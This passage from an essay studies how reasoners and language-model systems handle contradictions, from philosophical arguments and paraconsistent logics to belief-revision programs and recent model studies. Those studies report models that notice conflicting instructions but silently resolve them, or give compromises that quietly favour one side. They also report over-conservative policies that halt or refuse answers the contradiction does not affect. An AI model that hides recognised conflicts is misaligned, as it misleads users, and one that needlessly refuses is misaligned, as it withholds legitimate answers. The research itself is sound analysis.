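*The Essence of Structural Irrationality* attributes to Alex Worsnip the view that irrational combinations of attitudes are those that tend not to survive once a person is fully aware of them. The paper objects that people can knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do, so awareness doesn't always remove the conflict. The view is more plausible for a flat contradiction, since it is hard to imagine someone sincerely believing that the total is $1,420 and that it isn't. But Harman's own examples are sets of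 beliefs that can't all be true, not single beliefs that contradict themselves.

A more technical objection is that in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, which logicians call explosion. Suppose somebody accepts both that the total is $1,420 and that it is not. From the first claim, it follows that either the total is $1,420 or the employee flew to the Moon. But the second claim says that the total is not $1,420, so the employee must have flown to the Moon. The same steps would prove any other claim, including that she stayed at home.

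Harman answers that people don't have to believe everything their beliefs imply. When the implication is absurd, they can doubt a premise instead. A critic can still ask what is wrong with drawing the conclusion if someone is entitled to both premises, has time to think and sees that it follows. One reply is that the argument would work equally well for the opposite conclusion, so it gives no evidence for either. This explains why nobody should believe in the trip to the Moon, but it doesn't give a general test for identifying inferences that exploit a contradiction. Some logicians have instead designed logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply every conclusion.

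Suspending judgement also saves time, and it doesn't require believing both sides of the contradiction. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) makes a related point about Harman's rule that people shouldn't fill their minds with trivial beliefs. It argues that limited mental resources are at most a reason not to ask a question, and that once the question has come up, a person may answer it as the evidence supports. By the same reasoning, a lack of time could justify not opening the receipts, but it couldn't justify believing the stated total. Little is lost by suspending judgement on an expense report, but the writer of the preface would have to suspend judgement on the whole book.

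### Degrees of belief and degrees of incoherence

David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), instead describes the writer's position in terms of degrees of belief. The writer is 99% sure of each claim and about 5% sure that all of them are true. These degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so the writer doesn't need to revise them. Christensen argues that rationality requires this kind of coherence but doesn't require all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent.

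Harman objected that people can't reason this way except in special cases, because the memory and computation needed can grow exponentially. Thirty statements have more than a billion possible combinations of true and false. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) addresses this problem by examining how far a person's degrees of belief are from coherent, and whether getting closer is useful if they never become fully coherent.

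The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how getting closer to coherence can help. It is the sum of the squared differences between a person's confidence in each claim and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so a lower score is better. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the stated total is right and also 70% sure that it is wrong. The two figures add up to 140%, but they must add up to 100% to be coherent.

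| Confidence that the total is right | Confidence that it is wrong | Score if it is right | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Lowering confidence in both claims from 0.7 to 0.6 improves the score whichever is true, though the result is still incoherent. Staffel claims this kind of benefit for partial repair.

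In the last row, someone becomes coherent by picking a side. They do much better if they guess right and much worse if they guess wrong. If the two possibilities are equally likely, their average score is 0.58, the same as before. Making beliefs consistent without new evidence can therefore leave them no more accurate, which is a reason to be wary of resolving contradictions silently.

Degrees of belief also don't settle what to do. Someone who is 50% sure of the stated total still has to decide whether to pay it, check the receipts or ask the employee.

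### Excusable, sensible or justified

Feldman (1989), in a review of Harman's *Change in View*, accepts that a lack of time or ability refutes a flat ban on inconsistent beliefs. But he objects that Harman often writes about how people ought to reason without making clear what goal they ought to pursue. If an employer rewarded workers for holding many trivial beliefs, a worker might have a practical reason to acquire some, but the reward wouldn't make those beliefs reasonable in the usual sense.

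The same ambiguity affects the claim that it can be rational to leave a contradiction standing. It could mean any of these:

- **The contradiction is excusable.** Nobody should blame the person, given their time and ability.
- **Keeping it is the best available policy.** Every alternative would cost more than it is worth.
- **Each belief in it is justified.** The evidence supports every one of the conflicting claims.

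Cherniak's point about limited minds mainly supports excusing people who leave a contradiction unresolved. Harman's argument from lack of time supports a policy of sometimes leaving one unresolved, and the preface and lottery paradoxes concern whether inconsistent beliefs can be justified. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A clerk with one minute left before payroll closes might have an excuse for approving $1,420 despite a mismatch, but approving it without a note would still be a bad policy if she had time to add one. Leaving the mismatch alone might be the best policy even if she isn't justified in believing the stated total.

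### When repair is worth the cost

In practice, a model working for a user should decide by the value of computation. It should repair a contradiction if the expected loss from leaving it is greater than the loss from spending time and computation on the repair.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer costs the user $100 and a repair costs $0.40, including opening the receipts, reasoning about them and making the user wait. If the user asks who was paid in March, leaving the mismatch might cause a wrong answer one time in a thousand. The expected loss is 0.001 × $100 = $0.10, so the repair isn't worth it. If the user asks how much the company owes, the model might be wrong half the time without the repair. The expected loss is then 0.5 × $100 = $50, so the model should make the repair.

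This comparison leaves out the option of telling the user about the contradiction. A sentence such as "The items add up to $1,240, but the stated total is $1,420" costs less than a tenth of a cent to generate. Suppose reading it takes $0.05 worth of the user's time and lets the user avoid nine out of ten errors.

| Policy | Who was paid in March? | How much does the company owe? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it and say nothing | $0.10 | $50.00 |
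| Leave it and disclose it | $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06 | $0.05 + $5.00 = $5.05 |
| Repair it | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Disclosure is cheaper than silence for both questions. If silence is the only alternative, the model should repair the mismatch whenever the chance of an error is above 0.4%. Being able to disclose the mismatch instead raises that threshold to 3.5%. At a 1% chance of error, for example, silence costs $1, repair $0.40 and disclosure $0.15. Silence is cheapest only when the chance of an error is below about 0.06%.

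The result depends on the user reading the warning and knowing what to do with it. If the warning prevented only half the errors, disclosure would cost $0.10 on the question about who was paid, no better than silence. A model that reported every trivial mismatch could also lead users to ignore its warnings. But the table assumes that repair always works. If the receipts are missing, the model can't find the right total, and disclosure is the best policy left.

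How often people will use the information also matters. Johnston gives the example of someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture but will never think about welding again, so sorting them out would waste effort. But if an agent stores the expense report and expects five more questions like the one about March, silence would cost a total of $0.50, more than a single repair. These figures also assume that the mismatch affects only answers that depend on it. If it affects other answers too, the chance of an error is higher than one in a thousand.

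### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Philosophers developed these arguments for people, who have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether language models are subject to coherence norms, which require beliefs to fit together. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it.

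Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on what a model's internal states are for. A false belief is defective, but imagining something false is no mistake. A model trained only to predict text is held to a different standard: matching the text. That text contains many contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what its training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models are generally arational, even if they represent the world internally.

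Developers also train most commercial models further on human ratings of their answers, which can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this training can give a model's internal states the function of being true, and so make them beliefs. Since contradictory beliefs can't all be true, coherence norms would then apply. They acknowledge that the argument has a gap, because raters reward answers they believe are true, and those beliefs may be false.

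To apply norms about degrees of belief, they also need a way to measure a model's confidence in a claim *p*. They propose asking the model whether *p* is the case and calculating

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)),

where as(*p*) is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes", and ds(*p*) is the total probability of replies that disagree. Suppose a model is asked whether the stated total is right, and gives agreement a probability of 0.54 and disagreement 0.18. Its confidence is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. If the model is then asked whether the total is wrong, and the figures are 0.45 and 0.30, its confidence is 0.60. The two add up to 1.35, so they are incoherent.

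Hofweber and colleagues use a 1998 theorem by James Joyce to argue that a model trained for truthfulness should avoid incoherent degrees of belief. For any incoherent set, there is a coherent one with a better Brier score whatever the facts turn out to be. Their measure of a model's beliefs captures only what the model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie about its beliefs.

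It is even harder to show that a model violates a norm, because an inconsistent answer might be a failure of rationality or the result of learning successfully from inconsistent text. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. They report that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was, and they take this as evidence that rational norms affect models. But a model that merely learned to match its training text would show the same pattern.

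Even if coherence norms apply, a model that leaves the expense report as it found it may not violate them. The contradiction is in the document, and the model can consistently believe that the items add up to $1,240 and that the report gives a total of $1,420. Its beliefs would be inconsistent only if it also accepted every claim in the report. A model that discloses the mismatch and suspends judgement about the amount owed avoids this inconsistency.

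Whether a contradiction is worth resolving doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues note that people also call a system rational simply because it does what it is supposed to do. An operator can require a model to be rational in this sense when it handles contradictions, because the model's errors harm the user.

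## How a system can keep reasoning around a contradiction

A system that leaves a contradiction unresolved has to stop it from affecting unrelated conclusions. Classical logic offers no help because of explosion, which led from the disputed total to the employee's trip to the Moon. If *P* is "the stated total is right" and *Q* is any other claim, the derivation takes four lines:

1. *P* (premise)
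2. not *P* (premise)
3. *P* or *Q* (from line 1, because "*P* or *Q*" is true whenever *P* is)
4. *Q* (from lines 2 and 3, because at least one of *P* and *Q* is true and line 2 rules out *P*)

A program that followed these rules could prove anything from the expense report, so the user would learn nothing from its conclusions. Logicians and computer scientists have prevented this by changing the logic, reasoning only from consistent parts of the premises, giving up a premise, or setting the disputed claims aside.

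### Logics that tolerate contradictions

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not imply every statement. Classical logic is not paraconsistent, and neither are most of its standard alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* adds that paraconsistent logics let people call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd. The contradiction is then a feature of the theory that may deserve repair or further study.

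In the 1970s Nuel Belnap designed a paraconsistent logic for computers that receive information from several sources. It gives each claim one of four values to record what the sources have told the computer about it.

| Value | What the computer has been told | Example from the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| True | Only that the claim is true | The employee paid the hotel in March |
| False | Only that the claim is false | The hotel stay lasted five nights |
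| Both | That it is true and that it is false | The trip cost $1,420 |
| Neither | Nothing | The employee took a taxi |

An inference is valid in this logic if it never leads from claims that some source has called true to a claim that no source has called true. Let *P* now be "the trip cost $1,420", which has the value Both, and let *Q* be "the hotel stay lasted five nights", which has the value False. The computer has been told that *P*, "not *P*" and "*P* or *Q*" are true, so the first three lines of the derivation are acceptable. But no source has called *Q* true, so the fourth line doesn't follow.

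However, the computer also loses some useful inferences. If the employee paid by card or in cash, and didn't pay by card, most people would conclude that they paid in cash. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this inference in general, because "paid by card" might have the value Both. The logic also doesn't determine how much to reimburse.

### Reasoning from consistent parts

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to keep classical logic but apply it only to consistent parts of the premises, called maximal consistent subsets. The premises in such a subset can all be true together, and adding any of the remaining premises would cause a contradiction.

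The expense report can be written as four claims:

- **Items:** the listed amounts are right and complete, and add up to $1,240.
- **Total:** the stated total of $1,420 is right.
- **Rule:** the total must match the sum of the items.
- **Date:** the employee paid the hotel in March.

The first three can't all be true, but dropping any one of them restores consistency. This gives three maximal consistent subsets.

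| Claims kept | Claim dropped | Cost of the trip | Did the employee pay the hotel in March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, rule, date | Total | $1,240 | Yes |
| Total, rule, date | Items | $1,420 | Yes |
| Items, total, date | Rule | Two figures, with no rule to connect them | Yes |

Rescher and Manor called a conclusion a strong consequence if it follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a weak consequence if it follows from at least one. The March payment is a strong consequence, so the system can report it without settling the dispute. The figures of $1,240 and $1,420 are only weak consequences. A system may mention both as possibilities, but combining them would bring the contradiction back.

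The result depends on how the system divides the report into claims. If it treats the flight, the hotel, the meals and the completeness of the list as separate claims, then adding the total and the rule makes six claims that conflict. Dropping any one of them leaves a consistent subset. The hotel bill of $480 now appears in only five of the six subsets, so it isn't a strong consequence.

That caution is reasonable. If the hotel bill was really $660, that would explain the missing $180, but it would also mean the rate was $220 a night instead of $160, which may break the travel policy. A system that checks the hotel rate while the total is in dispute should therefore say that it is relying on the listed amount.

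### The cost of finding every subset

Three subsets are easy to list, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. If ten expense reports each contain one such conflict, together they have 3^10 = 59,049 maximal consistent subsets. Writing 50 tokens about each subset would take a model about 3 million tokens and cost $59 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price.

Much of this work is unnecessary when the conflicts don't interact. The system can handle each report separately and examine only 30 subsets, for about $0.03. This shortcut fails if the reports share a disputed claim, such as an exchange rate, because a change to that claim affects them all.

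Checking whether a set of claims is consistent can itself take a lot of computation. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of research on changing beliefs, describes exact revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case. This means that for the hardest problems, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Finding a single maximal consistent subset takes fewer checks. The system goes through the claims in order and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept, so 300 claims need at most 300 checks. But the order then determines which claims it drops. For example, the system drops the total if it comes after the items and the rule, but drops the items if they come last. Unless the order reflects how reliable the claims are, this choice is arbitrary, and if the system doesn't tell the user about it, this is silent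 resolution.

Even a complete list of subsets doesn't show which one describes the trip. That requires evidence such as receipts, and reading them takes time and money. Full repair can therefore exceed a budget because the logical search is too large or because reading the evidence takes too much time or money. For a single expense report, only the second reason matters.

### Keeping a record of reasons

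A system can avoid much of this search if it records why it holds each belief. In 1979 Jon Doyle described such a program, called a truth maintenance system. Almeida and Casals explain that it marks each belief as "in" (currently accepted) or "out", and stores the justifications that link beliefs.

Suppose the system accepts the stated total and concludes that the company should reimburse $1,420. It then adds up the items and finds the contradiction. The program handles this as follows:

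1. It traces the contradiction back through the stored justifications and finds that it rests on the items, the total and the rule.
2. It retracts one of these, say the total, and marks it "out".
3. It marks "reimburse $1,420" as "out" too, because that conclusion has no other justification.
4. It leaves the March payment "in", because that belief rests on the date beside the hotel entry.

Earlier programs often undid their most recent assumption first, even if it was unrelated to the contradiction. If such a program had read the hotel date last, it would have discarded the date and still had the contradiction.

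Doyle's program works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, published in 1986, keeps several available. It labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, and records combinations that lead to a contradiction.

| Conclusion | Assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The trip cost $1,240 | Items, rule |
| The trip cost $1,420 | Total, rule |
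| The employee paid the hotel in March | Date |
| Contradiction | Items, total, rule |

The system can now answer "what if the total is right?" without repeating its reasoning. It can also report the March payment without choosing between the two figures, because that payment depends on none of the disputed assumptions. However, the number of assumption sets can grow exponentially, as the number of maximal consistent subsets does.

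Most of these early systems ran only on small examples, though Almeida and Casals mention a few practical uses, including a program that diagnosed equipment faults. The method also relies on complete records. If the system approved a travel budget because of the $1,420 total but didn't store that link, the approval would stand after the total was retracted.

### Deciding what to give up

Truth maintenance finds the claims behind a contradiction but leaves open which one to drop. The theory of belief revision addresses that choice. Its standard version comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who also devised the preface paradox. They described how to revise a set of beliefs *K* when a new claim *a* arrives:

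*K* \* *a* = (*K* − not *a*) + *a*.

The system first removes enough beliefs that *K* no longer implies "not *a*", then adds *a* and whatever follows from it. It should change as little else as possible. If the employee reports a typing error in the total, the system gives up the stated total and adds the correction.

When a new claim contradicts a system's beliefs, several different small changes can usually restore consistency. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1990) reviews two extremes for the case where the belief set *K* includes everything its beliefs imply. If the system keeps one maximal subset of its old beliefs that is consistent with the new claim, it can end up with an opinion on every question, including those it had never considered. If it keeps only the beliefs that all such subsets share, it can lose everything except the new claim and its consequences.

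The usual compromise is to select the best subsets and keep only the beliefs they all share. The selection is based on ranking beliefs by how reluctant the system should be to give them up. For example, a company might rank receipts above typed amounts, and typed amounts above totals.

Doyle objects that the theory requires a complete ranking of all claims, while real systems have only partial preferences that sometimes conflict. A company may trust receipts over typed figures but not have decided whether an old receipt outranks a recent email. Doyle proves that no method of combining such preferences meets every condition a rational method should satisfy. A system may therefore have several equally good repairs and no principled way to choose among them, even with unlimited time.

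The standard theory also assumes that the new claim is right. Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, calls this "recency-prejudice" and gives the example of a newspaper article that describes Mars as the first planet from the Sun. Readers keep their existing beliefs about the planets and conclude that the article should have named Mercury.

### Setting disputed claims aside

Perlis argues that a reasoner should often accept neither side of a contradiction for a while. In one example, a man sees what looks like his wife's car on the road, though he believes hers is at the repair shop. Until he reads the number plate, he has evidence for two incompatible claims and should avoid drawing conclusions from either. He can still use his other beliefs, and he needs them to work out which claim is wrong. Perlis adds that this indecision may last indefinitely.

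Active logic, which Perlis and colleagues developed, builds this behaviour into a formal system by making reasoning take time. Each inference takes one step and uses only the beliefs held at the previous step. In a simple version, the derivation about the Moon fails like this:

1. At step 1, the system believes that the total is right, that the total is not right, and that the employee paid the hotel in March.
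2. At step 2, it records the contradiction and carries neither claim about the total forward. It may also infer that the total is right or the employee flew to the Moon, because that follows from a belief it held at step 1.
3. At step 3, it can't conclude that the employee flew to the Moon, because it no longer believes that the total is not right.

The system carries the belief about March forward at every step. This suits a system with a limited budget, because it can set the claims aside in one step and investigate them later. However, conclusions it drew from either claim before noticing the contradiction may remain, so it still needs a record of what depended on those claims.

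### Constraint solvers for language models

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) later applied these ideas to language models. It stored a model's yes-or-no answers outside the model and used a separate program, called a constraint solver, to find and reduce conflicts among them.

Each answer has a weight that reflects the model's confidence, and each rule has a weight that reflects its strength. The solver may overrule an answer or break a rule, but doing so adds the weight of that answer or rule to the total penalty. It looks for the set of answers with the lowest total.

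In one case, the model answered that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 0.9 and 0.7. It also believes that a pine is a tree. The rule that plants are not vertebrates has a weight of 1.0, and the rule that trees are plants has a weight of 0.8.

| Choice | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 1.0 for the rule about vertebrates | 1.0 |
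| Decide that a pine is not a vertebrate | 0.7 for the overruled answer | 0.7 |
| Decide that a pine is not a plant | 0.9 for the overruled answer, 0.8 for the rule about trees | 1.7 |

The solver decides that a pine is not a vertebrate. If the rule about vertebrates had a weight of only 0.5, the solver would get the lowest total penalty by leaving the contradiction in place. Weighted rules therefore let a system tolerate some conflicts, but the weights don't measure how much a conflict harms the user.

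The test covered 85 plants and animals and used 2,612 rules that the researchers supplied. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true statements the system accepted with the share of its accepted statements that were true. The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. When the system also showed the model relevant earlier answers before each new question, F1 reached 86.6%.

Two features of the test probably made the gain larger than it would be elsewhere. The model answered yes far too often, even to "A poodle is a bathroom", and many of the rules exclude such answers. Kassner and colleagues also used these rules to work out most of the answer key, so following them was likely to bring the model's answers closer to the key.

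The solver sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed that answer because rats have tails and catch mice. Together, several weak rules suggesting that a rat is a cat outweighed the strong rule against it.

BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules. Its successor, REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, asks the model for them. To answer a multiple-choice question, it works in four steps:

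1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "spiders give live birth".
2. It asks the model for reasons that would support the statement, then for reasons that would support those reasons, and so on up to a limit.
3. It asks the model whether it accepts each statement and each inference, and how confidently. It also adds the opposite of each statement.
4. A solver finds the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, and the system chooses an option from that set.

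REFLEX measures consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers obey.

| Test | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points while accuracy barely changed. A solver can make a model's answers consistent, but it adds no evidence about which are true. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the system's wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver had failed to correct.

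The method also uses a lot of computation. The network of statements and rules averaged more than 350 nodes per question, and the system has to query the model about most of them. That much computation may be worthwhile for a medical question, but it would be excessive for most expense reports.

Some later methods check the text of a reasoning trace for logical consistency instead of building a separate network of beliefs. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, cite *VeriCoT* (2026) as an example. They point out that such a check has to run on every request, and propose training the model to check its premises itself.

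### Halting at any contradiction

Conflict-Aware Fusion trains a model to check the premises before it draws any conclusions, and to stop if it finds a contradiction. In one problem, Anne is green or blue, and a chain of rules implies that she is cold, rough, young and nice. An added statement that Anne is not cold or not nice contradicts this, so the model must answer "False" to every question about the problem.

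The training starts with examples of checking the premises first. The model then learns to prefer traces that stop at a contradiction over traces that continue past it, and to treat differently worded versions of the same rule alike. Finally, it practises on problems where a logic program checks its answers.

After all four stages, models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 100% on both problems with contradictions and ordinary ones. The older GPT-4o gave the required answer to 56.0% of the questions with contradictions. The trained models' score on ordinary problems matters because a program that always answered "False" would also get every question with a contradiction right.

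Teaching a model to stop can damage its other reasoning. One alternative method in the study handled 69.0% of the problems with contradictions correctly but only 26.3% of the ordinary ones, and Bao and colleagues call it "over-conservative". All the test problems come from a single template, so the perfect scores don't show how well the policy would work on real documents.

The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish conclusions that depend on the contradiction from those that don't. A system following it would answer "False" when asked whether the employee paid the hotel in March, although nothing in the expense report contradicts that. It would also answer "False" to both "the total is right" and "the total is not right". Bao and colleagues chose this label because it made the answers easy to score, but a deployed system would do better to say it can't answer.

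Halting also becomes less practical as documents get longer. If 2% of expense reports have totals that don't match their items, a batch of 100 reports has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of containing at least one mismatch. A system that processed the reports together and stopped at any contradiction would reject most batches, even though about 98 of every 100 reports have matching totals.

The policy makes more sense when every conclusion depends on all the premises, or when a wrong answer would do much more harm than no answer. A proof checker, for example, should reject a proof with inconsistent assumptions. Bao and colleagues leave paraconsistent reasoning and priority rules for future work.

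### What an ordinary reasoning model lacks

An ordinary reasoning model has no explicit list of beliefs, so it can't mark a claim as "out" or look up which conclusions depend on it. Its working record is the text in its context window. A mechanism called attention determines how strongly each earlier part of that text influences the next token.

After the model writes "the total doesn't match the items", the figure of $1,420 is still in the text. Later steps can use it, and no separate program stops them. Containing the contradiction therefore depends on whether the model writes a clear warning and whether that warning influences the later steps. Finding out what current models do after they notice a contradiction requires testing.

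BeliefBank gives an early example of how a disputed claim can spread. The model normally answered that a poodle is a dog, but when the system reminded it of its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered that a poodle is not a dog. Other reminders helped. Given "a swallow is not a fish", the model correctly answered that swallows don't have gills. The model was much weaker than current ones, but both cases show that a single sentence in the context can change the answer to a related question.

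When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent's software may replace the earlier text with a summary. If the summary includes the $1,420 but leaves out the warning, the model no longer has any sign that the figure is in dispute.

The software around a model can supply some of what is missing. For the expense report, it could keep a short list such as this:

| Claim | Source | Status | Conclusions that depend on it |
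|---|---|---|---|
| The trip cost $1,420 | Stated total | Disputed | Amount to reimburse |
| The items add up to $1,240 | Model's calculation | Accepted | Amount to reimburse |
| The employee paid the hotel in March | Date beside the hotel entry | Accepted | List of March payments |

The software could add this list to each request, or leave out the disputed total when a question doesn't need it. A list of 200 tokens would add less than a tenth of a cent to the input cost of each request to Claude Opus 5.5. Making the list is harder, because the model would have to identify the claims and the links between them. If the model missed a link, the software would treat a conclusion that depended on the disputed total as safe.

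## What models do with contradictions they have noticed

A final answer rarely shows whether a model missed a contradiction or noticed it and answered anyway, so researchers also question models directly or read their reasoning traces.

### Following a chain past a contradiction

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on chains of simple rules. When the rules were consistent, most models scored at or near 100%, even on chains of 128 steps. The contradiction test used a much shorter chain, mixed with irrelevant rules:

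- If A then B, if B then C, if C then D, if D then E, and if E then F.
- A is true.
- C is false.

The model had to say whether F was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The premises conflict because the first two rules imply that C is true, but a model has to work through those rules to discover the conflict. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer.

| Model | "Indeterminate" answers |
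|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning version | 7.5% |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 0% to 0.3% |

The instruction-tuned models, which gave short direct answers, usually followed the chain and answered "True". None of the nine reasoning models reached 95%, the study's threshold for reliability. Each reasoning model in the table was tested on only 40 of these problems, so their ranking is uncertain.

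The effect of the contradiction's position differed between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered "Indeterminate" on 90% of problems when "C is false" came at the end and 55% when it came at the start. DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when it came at the start.

These scores probably understate how often the models noticed the conflict. The models had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and "True" is defensible, since contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic. Bao and colleagues required "False" for a similar problem. The best argument for "Indeterminate" comes from Rescher and Manor's method. Under that method, F is only a weak consequence, because F follows only if the model drops the claim that C is false.

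The study scored only the final label, so a model that noticed the conflict and still answered "True" got the same score as one that missed it. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, while most of the reasoning models were allowed 6,144 or 8,192, so the gap between the two groups could come from their training or from their token limits. The test also had no question that the contradiction left unaffected, so it could not show whether models can keep a contradiction from affecting unrelated answers.

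### What a direct question reveals

Lee and colleagues found better evidence that models stay silent about conflicts they have recognized. The models acknowledged conflicts in 72% of direct checks but declared them in 22% of task answers. The test used eight pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse. For each pair, the models answered 20 ordinary tasks and one question that directly asked whether they could satisfy both roles.

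The 22% includes only answers that said the roles were incompatible. Another 36% mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and 42% gave no sign of a conflict. For a user who counts a hint as a warning, 58% of answers contained one.

Some of the silent answers probably came from models that hadn't compared the roles, because only the direct question puts the two side by side. Similarly, a model asked only to approve the expense report might never add up the items.

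When the roles conflicted, the models followed one and dropped the other in 45% of answers. They compromised in 30%, answered for each role separately in 23% and refused in 2%. Almost no answers left the conflict unresolved. Answering for each role separately comes closest to containment, because the reader can see which advice belongs to which role.

Compromises were often less balanced than they looked. Of 4,348 answers labelled as compromises, 35% leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of compromises leaned towards the buyer. A user who assigned both roles to get neutral advice would often have received neutrally worded advice that favoured the buyer.

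The prompt's framing affected how models handled the conflict. Introducing the roles one after the other made separate answers more common, while blending their traits without naming them made models more likely to follow one side. On average, changing the framing shifted about 28% of answers between categories, compared with 3% for minor rewording. But the answers' lean changed much less, so Lee and colleagues don't recommend rewording as a remedy.

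### Whether models tell the user

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies conflicts between specific requirements, which leave less room for interpretation than conflicts between roles. For example, one prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. The researchers added up to nine kinds of conflict to each of 100 detailed writing and question-answering prompts.

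They first asked models whether each prompt contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9%. Then they gave six models the prompts as ordinary requests and sorted the responses into four categories:

1. The model answers without mentioning the conflict.
2. It points out the conflict and asks the user what to do.
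3. It points out the conflict, resolves it and answers.
4. It refuses for some other reason.

He and colleagues prefer that a model ask for clarification, because this leaves the choice to the user. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 also mostly answered without comment, although it was the best at detecting conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36% of cases and explained its own resolution in another 9%, so it disclosed a conflict less than half the time.

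Models disclosed conflicts more often when a prompt contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of responses to prompts with one or two, and in 64% of responses to prompts with five or six. When models resolved a conflict without mentioning it, they were more likely to satisfy the requirement that came later in the prompt.

An instruction to look for conflicts and ask about them made a large difference, but it also caused false alarms.

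| Model | Asks about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asks about a real conflict, with it | Asks when there is no conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Suppose 2% of requests contain a conflict. With this instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest false-alarm rate, would interrupt the user with a question on about 23% of requests. Only about 7% of those questions would concern a real conflict, so most users would soon stop reading them.

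These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The result still shows that detecting conflicts and disclosing them are separate abilities, since the model that was best at detecting conflicts was among those that usually didn't mention them.

### When a conflict becomes active in the reasoning

A contradiction can affect a model's reasoning trace even if the model never mentions it. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective conflicts from effective ones. An objective conflict exists in the material, or between the material and what the model learned in training. An effective conflict is one in which the model relies on incompatible facts while it reasons. For example, if a document gives the wrong population for a city, the conflict becomes effective only if the model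 uses both the document's figure and the one it remembers.

The researchers collected about 7,500 traces from three models that work with images and text. Each problem contained one objective conflict, which became effective in 78%, 79% and 90% of the traces, depending on the model. For conflicts between a document and stored knowledge, the figures were 86% to 89%. The conflict typically recurred several times in a trace, in short passages that together made up only 4% to 7% of the tokens.

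The researchers built the problems to provoke conflicts, and a language model labelled the passages. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often conflicts become active in ordinary use. A model can also rely on incompatible facts without noticing that they are incompatible, so these weren't necessarily known inconsistencies.

Tang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect an effective conflict from a model's internal activity as it writes. In one test, it missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflicting passages and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens belonged to such passages, only about one flag in five would be correct. Combining the signals across a whole trace identified the kind of conflict much more reliably, but this can only be done after the model has finished reasoning.

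Steering a model towards the source it already preferred was far easier than steering it towards the other. An operator who wants a model to trust documents over its own memory may therefore have the most difficulty with models that most strongly prefer their memory.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

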